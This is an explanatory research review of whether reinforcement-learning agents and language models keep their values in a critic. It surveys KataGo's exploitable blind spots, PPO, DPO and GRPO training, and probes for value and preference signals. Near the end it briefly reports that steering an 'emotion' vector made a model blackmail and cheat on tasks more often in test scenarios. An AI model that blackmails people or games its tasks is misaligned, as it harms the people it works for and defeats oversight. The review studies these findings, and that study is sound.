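In a typical game that KataGo lost, its value network put its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often only one move before the attacker captured the ring. This was a forecasting error, because the network had learned to predict the winner and predicted the wrong one. There is no sign that KataGo valued rings for their own sake, since the attacker had to lure it into making them. KataGo did little to save its stones, as we would expect of a player that wanted to win and was almost certain that it would.

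KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions with such rings. A later version that made 32 visits per move won all 50 of its games against the original attacker. But after more training, the attacker won 47 per cent of its games against the same version, which now made 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later version of this defence and two others. The two that involved practice against known attacks largely stopped those attacks. But new attackers that also captured rings often beat all three, even when the defending program made 65,536 visits per move:

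| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Practice from positions with rings, as of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 42% |
| A different type of neural network, a vision transformer | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play. A program that practises against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot, which is unlikely to punish its mistakes. The weakness may still exist, although the evidence here is a remark rather than a test. In August 2026 the Go champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people could beat the strongest programs by playing deliberately foolish, messy moves, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026).

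### What the errors imply about values

The walking agents that Ilyas and colleagues studied learned well even though their critics' estimates were off by about half. Their skill at walking must therefore have been stored partly in the policy. Their tendency to walk forward must have been too, because PPO trains the policy on the rewards themselves as well as on the critic's estimates. But the critics could still have guided the agents toward the right states, since a critic that halved every estimate would rank all the states correctly. Good performance from an agent whose critic ranked states badly would be stronger evidence that something other than the critic guided it.

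When an agent acts on a wrong estimate, its behaviour can change although its goal stays the same. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes a PPO agent in an environment with several rooms, where the best route went through the bottom room. Around the 50th round of training, the critic began to overestimate the value of places along the left wall. By the 60th, the policy had learned to avoid the bottom room. An agent trained with a modified algorithm, which spent longer evaluating each policy, overestimated these places less and learned to take the best route. The rewards were the same in both cases, so the first agent avoided the bottom room because of its critic's errors, not because it disliked the room.

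On Byrnes's account, though, an agent that chooses by its critic's estimates does want whatever the critic overrates. Suppose a DQN agent in state A overrates waiting at 9.5 and correctly rates advancing at 9. It will wait, and in some sense it wants to, but only as someone who has misread a timetable wants to board the wrong bus. If we corrected the estimate to 8.1, the agent would advance again, just as the traveller would change buses, and neither would have changed their goal. If an agent's values were simply its critic's estimates, the original estimate would not have been a mistake, and correcting it would have changed what the agent values.

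## What became of critics in language models?

Language models are a hard case for the view that an agent's values lie in its critic. For a few years, developers commonly trained them with PPO, which uses a critic. Most developers who publish their methods now train without one. Even when a model is trained with a critic, developers usually release the model without it.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement-learning terms, the state is the prompt plus everything written since, the action is the next token, and the language model is the policy. The reward usually comes only once, when the answer is finished.

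### Three networks in InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, which set the pattern for this kind of training. First, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers written by contractors. Next, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, OpenAI used PPO to train the language model to write answers that got a high score from the reward model. A small penalty on each token kept the language model from straying too far from the model trained in the first step.

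PPO also needed a critic, so the last step involved three networks that are easy to confuse:

- The policy writes the answer.
- The reward model scores the finished answer. It stands in for the contractors and stays the same while PPO runs.
- The value function, or critic, takes in an unfinished answer and estimates the score it will end up with, less any penalties still to come.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the policy has written "The capital is". The reward model would give Canberra 1 and Sydney 0, and the policy will write Canberra 80 per cent of the time. If we ignore the penalty, the correct value estimate is 0.8. If further training raises the policy's accuracy to 95 per cent, the correct estimate rises to 0.95, although the reward model would score both answers as before. The reward model therefore records what the contractors liked, while the critic's output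 also depends on what the policy is likely to do.

OpenAI started InstructGPT's critic as a copy of the reward model, which had 6 billion parameters. Reward models with 175 billion parameters were sometimes unstable in training, which made them less suitable as a starting point for the critic. The largest InstructGPT policy had 175 billion parameters, so its critic was about 30 times smaller.

### Learning directly from comparisons

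*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, usually called DPO, that needs neither a critic nor a separate reward model. It starts from the policy that would best balance reward against the penalty for straying from a reference model. That policy gives answer y to prompt x with probability

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows how to rearrange this formula to recover the reward from the policy:

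r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels out when we compare two answers. DPO therefore scores answers by the policy's own probabilities, and adjusts the policy until the answers people preferred score higher than the ones they rejected.

For example, let β = 1, and let the policy be twice as likely as the reference model to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the rejected one. The difference in reward is log 2 − log ½ = log 4. Under the standard formula for preferences, a person would choose the preferred answer 80 per cent of the time. Training keeps raising this figure. DPO treats a whole answer as a single action, so there are no unfinished answers for a critic to evaluate.

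### Replacing the critic with an average

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, kept reinforcement learning but replaced the critic with a simple calculation. In its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

Advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

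If a model writes 8 answers to a maths problem, and the 2 correct answers each earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.

| Answers | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 6 incorrect | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

On an easier problem, with 6 correct answers out of 8, a correct answer would get an advantage of only 0.58 and an incorrect one −1.73. The average reward therefore serves as a baseline, which is one function of the critic in PPO. If all 8 answers get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

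However, the average doesn't separate good steps from bad ones within an answer. Suppose one of the six incorrect answers starts with a clever idea that raises the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.8, but then has a mistake that reduces it to 0. With no discounting and λ = 0, PPO with an accurate critic would give the idea an advantage of 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55 and the mistake an advantage of 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. GRPO gives every token in the answer −0.58, so it discourages the clever idea as much as the mistake.

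With 64 answers per question, GRPO still raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent.

### Why developers gave up the critic

One reason was memory. A critic for a language model is usually another language model of similar size, and training it takes much more memory than running it. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) puts the requirement at 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter critic, or 16 bytes per parameter. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, says that switching to GRPO frees close to half the memory of a training run.

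The other reason was that critics often gave poor estimates. Because only the last token gets a reward, it is hard to learn an accurate value for each of the thousands of tokens before it. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the accuracy of PPO's critic on MATH problems. At each step of the model's reasoning, they had the model finish the answer 256 times and used the share of correct answers as the true value. They counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 0.05 of that value. The critic was rarely accurate at first and reached about 65 per cent accuracy by the end of training. Its errors were larger at later steps of the reasoning.

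They also sampled five next steps from the same point and checked whether the critics gave the best one the highest estimate. For most of training, the critics did little better than the one-in-five accuracy of random guessing. Yet they seemed well trained by a standard measure, as their estimates explained 70 to 90 per cent of the variation in returns.

A later experiment suggests how both findings could be true. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, showed a critic the first 256 tokens of various answers. When it compared an answer that would turn out correct with one that would not, it gave the correct one a higher estimate about 96 per cent of the time, mostly because its estimates reflected how hard each problem was. When both answers were to the same problem, it did barely better than chance, though this rose to 84 per cent with 4,096 tokens of each answer. Early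 in an answer, then, a high estimate from such a critic mostly means that the problem is easy, which gives us little reason to conclude that the model cares about easy problems.

Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with sampling. The model finishes the answer nine times from each step, and the average reward serves as the value estimate. These estimates were more accurate than the critic's, and the method matched PPO's best results in less time, even though each round of training took longer. So good value estimates helped the model learn, but they didn't have to come from a critic.

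### Repairing the critic

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance thought that PPO's problem was how developers trained the critic. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, they found that training a model on difficult maths with ordinary PPO quickly made its answers shorter and less accurate. The rule that checked the answers ignored their length, so something else in the training must have made them shorter.

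Yuan and colleagues traced the problem to copying the critic from a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. Suppose an answer's chance of being correct is 0.5 throughout, but the critic outputs 0.1 at the start, 0.3 in the middle and 0.5 near the end. Each part of the answer then appears to improve the model's prospects by 0.2. PPO adds up these apparent improvements, so early tokens get the most credit, whatever they contain. Yuan and colleagues concluded that this bias toward early tokens made the model write shorter answers.

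The usual setting of λ = 0.95 made the problem worse. In simulated robots, similar settings kept the critic's errors from affecting the policy much. But a language model's only reward may come thousands of tokens after the decision that earned it. Even 100 tokens before the reward, its weight has fallen to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The updates for early tokens therefore depend almost entirely on the critic.

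Yuan and colleagues made two changes. They trained the critic on answers from a fixed policy before PPO began, and they set λ to 1 for the critic's own targets while keeping it lower for the policy. They called the result VC-PPO and tested it on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with two limits on the length of the text:

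| Method | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 | not reported |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 38.9 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 48.8 |

A month later, *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) extended the method. Among other changes, it raised λ for longer answers, to 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. VAPO scored 60 on the 2024 AIME. DAPO, the best earlier method without a critic, scored 50, and ordinary PPO scored 5. Without the critic's early training, VAPO scored 11.

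These results are good evidence that a badly trained critic can ruin a language model, but weaker evidence that a good critic beats having none, because VAPO also included changes unrelated to the critic, such as extra training to imitate correct answers. Without that extra training, it scored 54, only 4 points ahead of DAPO.

### Critics in 2026

Most openly documented models are still trained without a critic. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) report in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that the open-source community has "largely abandoned critics" since DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1. Li and colleagues list recent models from DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and MiniMax trained without a value network.

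Outsiders can't tell whether the strongest models are trained with a critic, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish full accounts of their training. Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that value functions didn't play a very prominent role in current practice, but he said only that OpenAI's o1 was "ostensibly" trained on final scores. ByteDance used VC-PPO on an internal model, so at least one large company was using critics in 2025.

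Researchers have become more interested in critics again as language models take on longer tasks, such as operating a computer through typed commands. Each attempt takes a lot of computation, and GRPO needs several attempts at each task. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) brings back the critic so that a model can learn from one attempt per task. A follow-up, *Li²SAO* (2026), reports that the method depends on training the critic extensively early on. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) proposes a critic that reasons in words before it gives an estimate.

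Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO usually did better when each update used few attempts, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. On computer tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts per update, but the methods were within 0.6 points of each other with 2,048. One version of PPO with 128 attempts matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the compute. With 2,048 attempts, GRPO used less compute than PPO. In these experiments, the critic mainly made learning more efficient when data was scarce, which fits Sutskever's view that value functions speed up learning.

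Their critics also had information that the policy didn't. In maths, the critic received the correct answer and a worked solution. In computer tasks, it received the tests that would grade the result. This information improves the critic's predictions, but it also makes the critic harder to see as the part of the agent that holds its values. The critic is more like a teacher with an answer key, and it couldn't work the same way after release, when those answers and tests aren't available.

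Li and colleagues gave a critic a larger role by using it as the reward. They trained it to predict whether answers would be correct, froze it, and then trained the policy to get high estimates from it. The critic tended to give longer answers lower estimates, even among answers to the same problem that were all correct or all incorrect. When they used its raw estimates as rewards, the policy stopped reasoning. They fixed this by correcting the estimates for length and converting each one to pass or fail. The policy then did as well as one trained with real correctness labels. Training can thus turn a critic's bias into a habit stored in the policy, as it did in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues.

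### A critic kept after training

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) note in *Don't throw away your value model!* that developers usually discard a language model's critic or leave it unpublished. They kept the critics from several PPO-trained models and used them to help choose each token.

Their method searches ahead with the policy and the critic before it writes each token, much as AlphaGo does before each move. One test was to continue a gloomy text cheerfully. Given the opening "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one", the policy's most likely next word was "bad", and the text stayed gloomy. With the search, the most likely word was "person", and the text ended up cheerful.

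Over the whole test, the search raised the rate of cheerful continuations from 52 to 87 per cent. In the reverse task, continuing cheerful texts gloomily, it raised the success rate from 65 to 91 per cent. The policy was the same with and without the search, so the gains came from the critic and the search together. The gains were much smaller for a general chatbot, where people preferred the new answers by only 5 percentage points. By a simple estimate, the method is also 100 times slower than ordinary text generation when it runs 50 simulations per token, though reusing parts of the search saves some of that time.

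Both the critic and the search mattered. Results were worse when Liu and colleagues replaced the critic with the reward model, which had learned to score only finished text. When they used the critic to rate ten likely next tokens without searching any further ahead, the average reward on the chatbot task was 0.89, compared with 1.72 for the policy on its own, so following a critic's estimates closely can be worse than ignoring them.

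### The argument from removing the critic

Suppose a developer trains a language model with PPO and then deletes its critic. As with any PPO agent, this doesn't change what the model does. If it refused to help plan a burglary before the deletion, it will still refuse afterward. So if the model's values were in its critic, it has lost all of them without any change in its behaviour.

A model trained with DPO or GRPO never has a critic, even during training. Wei and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO could produce models with nearly the same test scores. Similar scores don't prove that two models care about the same things, but it would be odd if the PPO model had values during training and the GRPO model never had any, only because their developers calculated advantages differently.

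Released language models usually have no critic. This is a stronger objection than the behaviour at the permeable wall of the CoinRun agent, which had a critic that favoured something different from the policy.

### How a defender could reply

Someone who thinks values lie in the critic could accept that released language models have none. On Schroeder's theory, a program that can no longer learn from reward has no values, even if its developers kept the critic. But people predict what a model will do partly by asking what it seems to care about, such as honesty or avoiding harm. A defender of the critic would need another name for whatever makes those predictions work.

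A narrower claim would cover only agents that consult a critic when they act, as Byrnes's model-based agent does. A language model would then qualify only when it uses the search by Liu and colleagues. This position is coherent, because the search changes what the model writes. But the policy alone already continued gloomy texts cheerfully about half the time, so the critic can't have been the only source of cheerfulness.

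The defender might also say that the policy inherited its values from the critic. The shorter answers that Yuan and colleagues observed show that a critic can pass on a preference this way, but that preference is now in the policy. GRPO models had no critic, so they must have acquired their preferences some other way.

Another reply is that GRPO does have a kind of critic. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that the average over several answers can count as an estimate of the starting state's value. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites a more technical result, that GRPO implicitly computes something like a value. But the average over answers exists only in the training code, and the policy never receives it as an input. In the example with 8 answers, the average of 0.25 means that the model solves the problem a quarter of the time, which measures its ability rather than how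 much it cares.

The defender's best reply is probably that a language model can estimate value without a separate critic. As it writes, it might track how well its answer is going and use this to choose what to write next. Researchers have found signs of value estimates inside language models. If these estimates guide the model's choices, the defender could say that the model's values lie in whatever part of it estimates value while it acts, even if no engineer designed that part. Deleting the critic used in training would then leave the model's values intact. Experiments could test this version of the view, since changing the internal estimates should change what the model does.

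## Do language models form value estimates without a critic?

There is a mathematical reason to expect language models to estimate value even without a critic, and several groups have looked for such estimates in the models' internal activity.

### Values inside probabilities

A soft-optimal policy maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. It favours actions with high Q-values but never rules out the others. Its probabilities follow the formula that soft actor-critic uses as a target:

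π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) / β) / Z(s)

Here β is the temperature, and Z(s) is the sum of exp(Q(s, a) / β) over all actions. If we define V(s) as β log Z(s), then Z(s) = exp(V(s) / β), and the formula becomes:

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β)

Taking the logarithm of both sides gives:

log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β

The log-probability of an action is therefore its advantage divided by the temperature. Here V(s) includes the bonus for unpredictability, so it is higher than the average of the Q-values.

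Suppose the Q-values in state A of the worked example are 9 for advancing and 8.1 for waiting, and the temperature β is 1. Then V(A) = log(e⁹ + e⁸·¹), or about 9.34. The log-probability of advancing is 9 − 9.34 = −0.34, so the probability of advancing is 71 per cent and that of waiting is 29 per cent. Someone who knew only these two probabilities and the temperature could calculate, without a critic, that advancing was better by 0.9.

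*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) applied this relation to language models, treating each token as an action. It showed that a DPO model implies a score for each token, β log(π / π_ref), where π_ref is the reference model, even though it is trained on comparisons between whole answers. If the policy is soft-optimal, this score equals r + V(s′) − V(s), which is the TD error without discounting. A high score would then mean that the token improved the answer's prospects.

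Rafailov and colleagues tried this on a small model that had learned to summarise Reddit posts. The writer of one post had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and received an offer of 38,000 for an entry-level job. They changed a correct summary so that the offer was 250,000 and the job was in management. The token scores changed at the false details and barely changed elsewhere, although the model had been trained only on judgements of whole summaries. In PPO, the critic helps to work out which parts of an answer deserve credit. But they gave only a few examples as an illustration and did not measure the effect.

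They also proved that searching for the best answer with an ideal value function is equivalent to searching for the most probable answer under a soft-optimal policy. In practice, keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step improved the DPO model's win rate by 10 to 15 per cent, similar to the gains other researchers had reported from searches that used a separate value function. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and worse.

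### Any policy fits the formula

The relation also works in reverse, which limits what we can learn from it. For any policy that gives every action some probability, the formula holds exactly if we set Q(s, a) to β log π(a|s) plus any number that is the same for all actions in the state. Probabilities of 71 and 29 per cent fit Q-values of 9 and 8.1, 0.9 and 0, or 100.9 and 100 equally well. The temperature is also a free choice, and setting it to 10 would make advancing better by 9 instead of 0.9.

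Rafailov and colleagues accept this and conclude that every language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward function, though that reward function may be very erratic. The arbitrary number plays the same role as the potential in reward shaping.

A weather program might give a 70 per cent chance of rain and a 30 per cent chance of dry weather. If we treat these forecasts as a policy with a temperature of 1, rain has a Q-value 0.85 higher than dry weather, but we would not conclude that the program values rain. Similarly, for a language model that has only learned to predict text, the same calculation would assign higher values to more common phrases. Researchers have to examine a model's internal computations to find out whether it estimates value.

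### Reading value from a model's activity

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) cite the soft-optimal relation as a reason to look for value estimates, not as evidence that they exist. They studied open models, mostly on maths problems, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The value of an unfinished answer is therefore the probability that the model will complete it correctly.

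To read this value, they trained a probe, a small separate network that takes the model's hidden state (the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next) as input. Because they trained it by TD learning, the probe is itself a critic, but it has no effect on the model. If the probe predicts well, the hidden state contains information about value, but the model may not use that information.

Xu and colleagues call each number in the hidden state a neuron. They removed up to 99 per cent of the probe's inputs, starting with the least important, and its predictions hardly got worse. They named the remaining inputs, less than 1 per cent of the total, "value neurons".

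The main tests took place before the model had written any of its answer. The measure was AUC, the chance that a problem the model goes on to solve gets a higher estimate than one it goes on to fail. Guessing gives 0.5. The averages cover four models and two sets of problems:

| Predictor of success | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.67 |
| Length of the question | 0.62 |
| Simple probe on the whole hidden state | 0.60 |
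| The model's stated confidence | 0.52 |
| Probability of the model's first token | 0.48 |

The value neurons did best, but only slightly better than question length, which beat them on the smallest model. Their score is also somewhat inflated, because it comes from whichever amount of pruning worked best. Before the answer begins, the estimate may largely reflect how hard the problem is, like the early estimates of the critics Li and colleagues studied. At the end of an answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

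These estimates don't seem to come from a critic used in training. Xu and colleagues compared a Qwen model that had not gone through reinforcement learning with two models that other developers had trained from it using reinforcement learning. The original model's probe shared about 44 per cent of its value neurons with each later model's probe, compared with the 1 per cent expected by chance. Learning to predict text may be enough to produce such estimates, because a worked solution that has gone wrong tends to continue differently from one that is going well.

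In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues had already reported signs of TD learning inside Llama 3 70B. They studied in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in its prompt.

### Neurons that track surprises

Xu and colleagues also looked for "dopamine neurons", whose activity would track the TD error. They divided answers into paragraphs and estimated the value at the end of each by having the model finish the answer several times. They trained a second probe to predict the TD errors, using only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3.

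In the examples they show, one neuron's activity rose sharply when the model found the key step in a problem and dropped when it made a mistake. The overall results are less clear, with a correlation of 0.28 between the probe's predictions and the actual errors, averaged over all the layers of one model. The correlation fell to 0.15 when they included changes as small as 0.1.

The probe was still useful for guiding search. Xu and colleagues had models write four versions of each paragraph and kept the one with the highest predicted error, meaning the most unexpected progress. Three models averaged 72.3 per cent on MATH500, a set of competition problems, compared with 66.1 per cent when the paragraph was chosen at random. But the researchers' search procedure, not the models themselves, used the estimates.

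### What happens without the value neurons

To test whether a model needs its value neurons, Xu and colleagues silenced some of them, by setting them to zero, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model worked on MATH500. They silenced 1 per cent of the neurons in a single layer. For comparison, they silenced random neurons and the neurons that Wanda, a standard method, ranks as most important. With no neurons silenced, the model solved 75.2 per cent of the problems.

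| Layer | Value neurons silenced | Random neurons silenced | Wanda's choice silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 73.4 |

In another comparison, silencing neurons that a probe used to predict the next token did no harm in any of the four layers, so silencing neurons a probe relies on isn't enough to cause the damage.

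The harm seemed specific to reasoning. Silencing the value neurons in layer 2 reduced accuracy from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent on GSM8K, a set of easier maths problems, and from 82.2 to 66.2 per cent on ARC, a test with science questions. Accuracy changed little on two tests of factual recall, from 42.6 to 46.2 per cent on one and from 27.2 to 24.2 per cent on the other. Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons might be specifically related to reward.

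A simpler explanation is that reasoning takes longer to write out than a fact. If silencing the neurons caused a mistake that ruined the answer at one token in 500, a five-token answer would avoid such a mistake 99 per cent of the time, but a 400-token answer would avoid one only 45 per cent of the time. To rule this out, the experiment would need long answers that require little reasoning.

Xu and colleagues caution that a probe trained on different answers might pick out different neurons. The value neurons might also overlap with the few unusually large numbers in the hidden state, and removing those could disrupt the model whatever they represent. Silencing several kinds of outsized or dominant neurons in layer 2 lowered MATH500 scores by at most 9.4 points, much less than silencing the value neurons did, but Xu and colleagues still call their results preliminary and not conclusive evidence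 of cause and effect. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication but don't give its results.

Even if the value neurons are necessary for reasoning, the model may not use them as a forecast. Raising or lowering the forecast would test this better than deleting it. If the model acts on the forecast, raising it should make the model persist with a failing approach, and lowering it should make the model abandon a good one. Xu and colleagues leave such experiments for later.

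### A signal of how things are going

*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) comes closer to this test. Williams (2026) describes the experiment in *Do bots feel bad?*, a review of the evidence that language models have states resembling pleasure and displeasure. A small language model was trained with reinforcement learning to find its way through a maze of emoji. One emoji brought a reward and another a punishment, and neither had good or bad associations beforehand.

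The researchers took the model's average activity on paths that ended at the punished emoji and subtracted its average activity on other paths. They did the same for the rewarded emoji. The two resulting directions in the model's activity were nearly opposite, like the two ends of one scale.

Adding the punishment direction to the model's activity while it worked on unrelated problems made it doubt and restart sound reasoning, lose confidence in its answers and refuse more requests. Adding the reward direction made it more confident and more compliant. A copy that had never seen the maze reacted the same way, so the scale must have existed before the maze training. The paper interprets this scale as an estimate of how well the model is doing relative to its goals.

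This signal is the closest thing to a critic that acts while the model is running, because changing it changes whether the model carries on. But it may register results more than it predicts them. Williams points out that the researchers took the directions from moves that reached an emoji. When they checked the scale on maths problems, they measured it just after telling the model whether its answer was right. In Pober's terms, they could have measured received reward instead of expected reward. The researchers also found no separate scores for each possible move, which a critic would need to guide the model's choices.

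### Why a forecast is not a preference

A model can represent how likely it is to answer correctly without valuing correct answers. Xu and colleagues chose correct answers as the reward for their probe, but they could have trained a probe to predict whether an answer would contain a semicolon. If that probe had worked, it wouldn't have shown that the model valued semicolons.

Forecasts and preferences can also rank the same options differently. A student may expect full marks on an easy exercise and still prefer to spend the evening on a problem they probably can't solve. Similarly, the model might estimate its chance of success at 0.95 for a simple sum and 0.2 for an olympiad problem, but we couldn't infer from those estimates which one it would pick. Williams makes a related point about feelings, noting that a cool-headed chess player can keep track of how a game is going without much pleasure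 or displeasure.

### Steering a choice between tasks

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and let them pick one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included maths, coding, fiction and harmful requests. The researchers used these choices to score each task by how reliably the model picked it.

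Next, they trained a simple probe to predict these scores from the model's activity after it read a task. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the actual scores at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. A probe trained on a separate program's summary of each task's topic did worse, so the first probe probably picked up more than the topic.

The probe's weights define a direction in the model's activity, which Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector. They added this vector to Gemma's activity on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. At the strongest setting, Gemma chose the task with the added vector about 99 per cent of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that task about 1 per cent of the time. Adding a random direction of the same size had no effect. The preference vector changed Gemma's choices even when one task was harmful and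 the other harmless.

The probe also tracked changes in the model's preferences. Telling the model in the prompt that it adored cheese raised the probe's scores for tasks about cheese, roughly in line with the model's choices.

One reason for caution is that the same method had no comparable effect on Qwen, the larger model. Williams also notes that removing the direction left the model's ordinary choices essentially unchanged, so the direction can override a choice but isn't needed to make one. Removing the value neurons, by contrast, does great damage, but nobody has shown what raising their activity would do.

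The preference vector also distinguishes true statements from false ones, though truth has little to do with which task a model would rather do. It may therefore represent something broader than wanting, such as whether a response is a good one to give.

### Whose preferences are they?

Gilg and colleagues also asked Gemma to play other characters, including an evil one. The probe scored harmless responses 4.52 higher than harmful ones when Gemma played its usual helpful assistant, but scored harmful responses 1.15 higher when Gemma played the evil character. A probe on the separate program's summaries of the same conversations did not show this reversal.

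Steering also worked on the other characters, moving the chance of choosing a given task from about 5 per cent to about 95 per cent on average across six of them. In open-ended conversations, adding the preference vector could make the evil character more evil. The vector seems to represent a favourable evaluation by whichever character the model is playing, so finding it in a model doesn't tell us what the model values. We also need to know which character the model is playing and whether any preferences persist across characters. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of preferences independent of character.

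Butlin, who worked on the study, says in his slides that the effect seems to come more from how models represent characters than from reinforcement learning. If so, the preference vector has the same origin as a model's ability to write convincing characters, including villains, and a different origin from a critic, which learns by predicting reward.

### Emotion concepts and preferences

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found something similar at Anthropic in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions, which gave them an "emotion vector" for bliss, hostility and each of the others.

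To relate these vectors to the model's preferences, the researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The model tended to prefer activities that activated the "blissful" vector and to avoid those that activated the "hostile" one.

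They then took half of the activities and added emotion vectors to the model's activations on the words describing them. The "blissful" vector raised these activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would choose it about 77 per cent of the time with the "blissful" vector and about 15 per cent with the "hostile" one. Across 35 emotions, vectors that better predicted the model's preferences also tended to change them more, with a correlation of 0.85.

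The vectors affected behavior as well as stated preferences. In test scenarios, strengthening the "desperate" vector made the model blackmail and cheat on its tasks more often. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail, so the effect didn't depend simply on whether a feeling was good or bad.

These vectors also become active when the model reads about the emotions of a user or a story character, and they seem to come largely from its early training on human text, so it would be a stretch to call them the model's own desires or feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that represented the assistant's own emotional state, although they say the model could track it in other ways. They conclude that concepts of emotion influence what the model does, and they take no position on whether it feels anything.

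### Which findings resemble a critic, and which a desire?

| What researchers found | What it tracks | What happened when they changed it | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | The chance of a correct answer | Silencing them severely damaged reasoning | A critic's estimate |
| Dopamine neurons | Sudden changes in that chance | Not tested directly | A TD error |
| Functional welfare axis | How well a task is going | The punishment end caused doubt and refusals | A critic or a reward signal |
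| Preference vector | Which task the model picks | Adding it controlled Gemma's choices | A desire |
| Emotion vectors | The emotion relevant to the text | Adding them shifted preferences and conduct | An influence on desires |

The value neurons resemble a critic because their estimates can turn out to be wrong, whereas nothing could show that Gemma was wrong to prefer a maths problem to a poem. Arpaly and Schroeder would presumably count these neurons' estimates as predictions.

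They might not count the preference vector as a desire, though, because a released model usually no longer learns from reward. The same problem arises on Pober's theory. The preference vector more plausibly counts as a desire on the more common view that desires are dispositions to act, because adding the vector to a task makes the model do that task.

Anyone who claims that a language model's values lie in its internal value estimates needs to show that a single quantity both predicts reward and guides the model's choices. So far, the best evidence that a quantity predicts reward and the best evidence that a quantity guides choices concern different quantities in different models.

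An experiment could compare a model's forecast of success with its preference score. Suppose a model could easily write a convincing scam email and would probably fail at a hard maths problem, but chooses the maths problem when offered both. Its forecast of success would be higher for the email, and its preference score would be higher for the maths problem. Researchers could raise and lower each quantity separately to see which one changed the choice. If only the preference score did, the defender could still say that the model's values lie in that score, but would have to stop calling it an estimate of future reward.
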